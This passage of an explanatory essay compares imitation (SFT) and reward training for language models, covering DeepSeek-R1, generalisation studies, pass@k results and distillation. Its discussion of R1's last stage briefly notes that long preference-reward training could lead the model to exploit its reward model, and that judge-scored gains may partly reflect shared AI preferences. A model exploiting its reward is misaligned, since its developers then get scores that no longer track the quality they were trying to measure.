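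For stories and essays, a judge gives graded scores, so one of 16 drafts will nearly always score higher than the rest. But if all 16 are ordinary, training only reinforces the best ordinary draft. Good demonstrations could help by leading the model to produce more ambitious drafts.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek tested how much a model could learn from rewards without any demonstrations. It trained R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from a base model with 671 billion parameters. For each question, the system sampled 16 answers. A program rewarded correct results, such as the right number or code that passed its tests, and the placement of reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek put no other constraint on how the model reasoned. It skipped supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human solutions, which often leave out the checking and second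 thoughts that led to an answer, would limit what the model tried.

Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million in total. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the average human competitor's score. A majority vote over 16 answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. The model's answers became much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

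DeepSeek used no demonstrations in R1-Zero's post-training, but the base model had already been trained on many. Its pre-training data included a lot of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek noticed that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this data enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could select from. The starting accuracy of 15.6 per cent was high enough for training on rewards to work.

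### Why R1 put examples back

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. It was also weak at writing and open-ended questions because its training covered only reasoning tasks. DeepSeek says it added examples mainly to improve the user experience.

Most of these examples began as R1-Zero's own text. DeepSeek collected thousands of prompts, sampled several solutions to each, and kept the correct and readable ones. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more solutions in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on this "cold-start" data and continued with further stages:

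| Stage | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science | Following instructions | Chat, scored by an AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, rewards only | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Base model after cold-start examples | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After fine-tuning on a larger, broader set | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| After reinforcement learning with mixed rewards | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

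The cold-start examples produced a model that followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but was worse at maths. Reinforcement learning then closed most of the maths gap. The finished R1 still scored 4 points below R1-Zero in science, and 78.8 per cent to R1-Zero's 88.1 on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, so making the model more readable seems to have lowered some of its scores. DeepSeek also found that a reward for keeping to one language slightly lowered performance, but kept the reward because people preferred the result.

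The jump in the chat score at the end is harder to interpret. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses that another of its language models had compared. An AI judge also produced the chat score, so part of the gain may reflect preferences that the two judges share.

R1-Zero could train for 10,400 steps because its rewards were hard to exploit. In R1's last stage, DeepSeek used preference rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, since longer training could lead the model to exploit the reward model. DeepSeek says a reliable reward is difficult to build for tasks such as writing, so for these it used human annotation to create supervised examples, then ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero therefore shows that a model can do without demonstrations when a program can check its answers, but it is much weaker evidence that a model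 can do without them for essays and fiction.

### Memorising or generalising

Chu and colleagues gave the dispute over the two methods its slogan, "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". They trained a model on one version of a task and tested it on another. In a card game, it had to combine four cards into a sum that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, the model learned to answer with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same amount of computation:

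| Test with changed rules | Before | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The damage from imitation is much larger here than the benefit from rewards. The fall from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent suggests that the model kept giving compass directions whatever the instructions said. The reinforcement learning set-up also let the model revise its answer after feedback from a checking program. The card game score under changed rules rose by 6 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only half a point with one round. Much of the advantage of reinforcement learning may therefore come from practice at revising.

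*MEM1* (2025) found a similar collapse in systems that answer several questions at once. The researchers trained one version with rewards on pairs of questions and fine-tuned another on tasks with one to three questions. On tasks with six questions, the version trained with rewards scored 1.63 and the fine-tuned version scored 0.09.

Critics reply that such comparisons give SFT too little data, or poor data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on maths problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, but it used eight answers per problem, while SFT usually uses one. When the researchers gave SFT as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000, it came close to the same result. When they added 98,000 incorrect answers, so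 that both methods had the same total, SFT matched reinforcement learning. The incorrect answers may have helped because they still contained sound intermediate steps.

SFT did best, outperforming reinforcement learning, when 90 per cent of its examples came from the model already trained with reinforcement learning and 10 per cent from a larger model. That weakens the criticism, because producing most of those examples requires running reinforcement learning first. Some of the measured differences also look like formatting problems. After fine-tuning on one answer per problem from the larger model, Qwen scored 1.1 per cent on a multiple-choice test where guessing would give about 10.

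Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tested the quality of the examples more directly, and their experiment includes human text. They fine-tuned Qwen3 14B, a base model, on three sets of solutions to the same 20,000 or so maths questions:

| Solutions in the training data | Maths | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
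| Written by people | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Written by an AI model, short | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Written by an AI model, with full reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |

The human solutions were short, varied in quality and sometimes skipped steps. Training on them made a capable model worse at everything in the table, including the task they were meant to teach. This is the most direct evidence so far that noisy human demonstrations can harm a capable model. But noise may not be the only cause. The AI-written solutions came from a larger model in the same family, so their wording was probably more familiar to the model being trained, and Ren and colleagues had kept only those with correct answers. A weaker base model, InternLM2.5 20B, also got worse at maths after training on the human solutions, its score falling from 53.7 to 45.7 per cent.

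Ren and colleagues also found that brief training can make SFT look worse than it is. When models were trained on the full reasoning, their scores on other subjects often fell at first, then recovered and rose above the base model's over eight passes through the data. With the human solutions, scores recovered little or not at all. In a comparison on the same questions, SFT beat GRPO on five reasoning tests, but it used a stronger model's solutions as training data, and Ren and colleagues don't claim a general advantage for it.

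Imitation can generalise when the examples are good, complete and numerous. The experiments that support the slogan mostly tested training on narrow examples, and a set of annotators' answers may be narrow, noisy or both.

### Whether rewards add new abilities

A model that generalises well after reinforcement learning may only have become more reliable at what it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. When $k is large, a model that rarely solves a problem scores almost as well on it as a model that solves it reliably.

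In a hypothetical example with two problems, a base model solves the first in 30 per cent of attempts and the second in 2 per cent. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts but never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 16 to 45 per cent, while its average pass@256 falls from nearly 100 to 50 per cent.

Yue and colleagues found this crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model beat its reward-trained version by about 9 percentage points when each had 128 tries. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 school maths problems that it rarely solved, they found at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of the problems. In a smaller check on two competition problems, the base model also assigned high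 probability to the reward-trained model's solutions. By contrast, a small model fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 beat its own base model at every number of tries. These results suggest that imitating a better model adds abilities, while reward training makes a model more reliable at what it can already do.

Part of the loss may come from sampling too few answers per problem. Yue and colleagues sampled eight in training, and a problem that the model solves 2 per cent of the time is solved at least once in only 15 per cent of such groups. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites later work that attributes the lost problems to these small groups. Sampling 32 answers helped slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

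Results from 2026 are mixed. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues from a mathematical model that every gain in success on a single attempt reduces success over many attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3 14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. Those pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the drop could reflect a single problem.

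*AuXSpec* (2026), which trains models to write formal specifications for computer programs, found no crossover. Within 256 tries, only the model trained with rewards solved 33 of the problems, and only the fine-tuned model it had started from solved one other. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) warns that length limits can distort such comparisons. In one test, a limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 31 per cent of the base model's answers and 12 per cent of the trained model's, which makes the base model look weaker than it is.

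Other researchers ask whether rewards can teach a model to combine skills it already has. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model that had learned the separate skills learned to combine them through reinforcement learning, and the model from before reinforcement learning did not match it even with 512 tries. When fine-tuning had already taught the combination, the earlier model matched the later one within 32 tries. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a similar result by Yuan and colleagues, whose models learned two functions separately and then learned to apply one after the other. *Select and Improve* notes that this conflicts with its own result on chained algebra problems.

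Two further studies fit the idea of recombination. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that a model trained only with rewards on a number puzzle could handle more numbers than it had practised with, as well as new shapes of expression. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) tracked 60 basic skills in models that operate a computer by typed commands. Skills that were rare before reinforcement learning mostly stayed rare, and the improvement seemed to come from how the models selected and combined skills.

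Training on rewards probably can't give a model a skill it lacks, but under some conditions it can lead the model to combine its existing skills in ways it otherwise almost never would. This may be enough for prose, because a good story mostly combines techniques that a strong model already has.

### Mixtures in a single stage

Some methods apply imitation and rewards together instead of one after the other. In the simplest form, training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

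$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)-(1-\lambda)\,J(\theta)$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward and $\lambda$ sets the share of imitation. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several variants. SRFT combines the two objectives in a single stage. Another method gives the model the opening of a demonstration to imitate and rewards it for its own continuation. A third switches to imitation when the model's success rate drops below a threshold. ReLIFT uses demonstrations only for the hardest questions.

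When a strong model is trained with noisy demonstrations, a fixed $\lambda$ keeps pulling it towards the annotators' average throughout training, even on prompts where it already writes better than they do. Methods that use demonstrations only when the model fails avoid most of this pull, but they need a reliable way to recognise failure.

### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student model writes a response and a teacher model scores every token of it. The reward for token $t$ is the difference between the two models' log-probabilities:

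$$r_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. If the student gave a word a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.8, the reward is +0.47. If the teacher would have given it 0.05, the reward is −2.3. Averaged over the student's own responses, the sum of these rewards is minus the reverse KL divergence, $-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)$.

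This gives the student feedback on every token, as a demonstration does, but the feedback is on the student's own text, including passages where it has gone wrong. Human text can't be used this way directly, because it contains only the words the writer chose, and no writer could state the probability of each word in someone else's draft. Developers could fine-tune a teacher on good human writing and have it score the student's text, but the student would then be trained to match the teacher's faults as well as its strengths.

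On-policy distillation needs a teacher that is better than the student at the task. Developers of the strongest models can make their own teachers by training several copies of a model with reinforcement learning, each in a different field. A single student then answers prompts from every field, and the specialist in each prompt's field scores the student's tokens. Xiaomi used this multi-teacher form for MiMo-V2-Flash, an open model it described in January 2026.

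Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, also describes training specialist models. The company trained one model for science and mathematics, one for programming and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety, then combined them into one. It used self-distillation but did not distil from other companies' models. Microsoft AI says it avoided this because imitation, though a faster way to acquire abilities, leaves a model less steerable and less robust in long reinforcement learning runs.

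### What people still write

By developers' own accounts, models now write most of the fine-tuning text. For R1's larger fine-tuning set, *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports about 600,000 reasoning examples, all correct answers from an earlier version of the model. Another 200,000 examples, covering other tasks, came from an older fine-tuning set or from DeepSeek-V3. People edited and checked the few thousand cold-start examples but didn't solve the problems themselves. Jiang and colleagues also found that published applications from 2023 to 2025 increasingly combined SFT with reinforcement learning and relied on data generated by open models.

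Microsoft AI went further with its 2026 model, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first being trained on any reasoning examples. It scored 97.0 per cent on the 2025 AIME. Microsoft AI still pre-trained the model on 30 trillion tokens of human-generated text. The company used no text generated by language models at that stage and tried to remove AI-written pages from its sources.

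People now put more of their effort into choosing questions and deciding how to check the answers. DeepSeek concludes that strong reasoning depends on hard questions, a reliable checking program and enough computation, rather than on large-scale human annotation. Its reasoning questions included 26,000 in mathematics and 22,000 in science, but it left out mathematical proofs because they were too hard to check.

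For programming, DeepSeek used existing solutions to check its test cases. A language model wrote candidate test cases for more than 7,000 competition problems. DeepSeek discarded any that known correct programs failed, then chose from the rest those that known faulty programs failed. The reward therefore relied on existing solutions, but the model didn't have to imitate them.

People also still supply preferences and final judgements. Microsoft AI trained its model on human preference and safety signals as well as checkable tasks, and had people compare its responses side by side with those of other models. For writing, a good prompt with a rubric that experts trust is the equivalent of a hard question with a program that checks the answer. Meta tries to provide this through expert-aligned rubrics, and Ye and Benton through expert feedback.

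DeepSeek's report dates from January 2025, and the developers of the strongest closed models publish much less about their fine-tuning data. Outsiders therefore can't say how many responses people still write to train the leading models of late 2026, or how much of that writing is fiction and essays, which no program can check.
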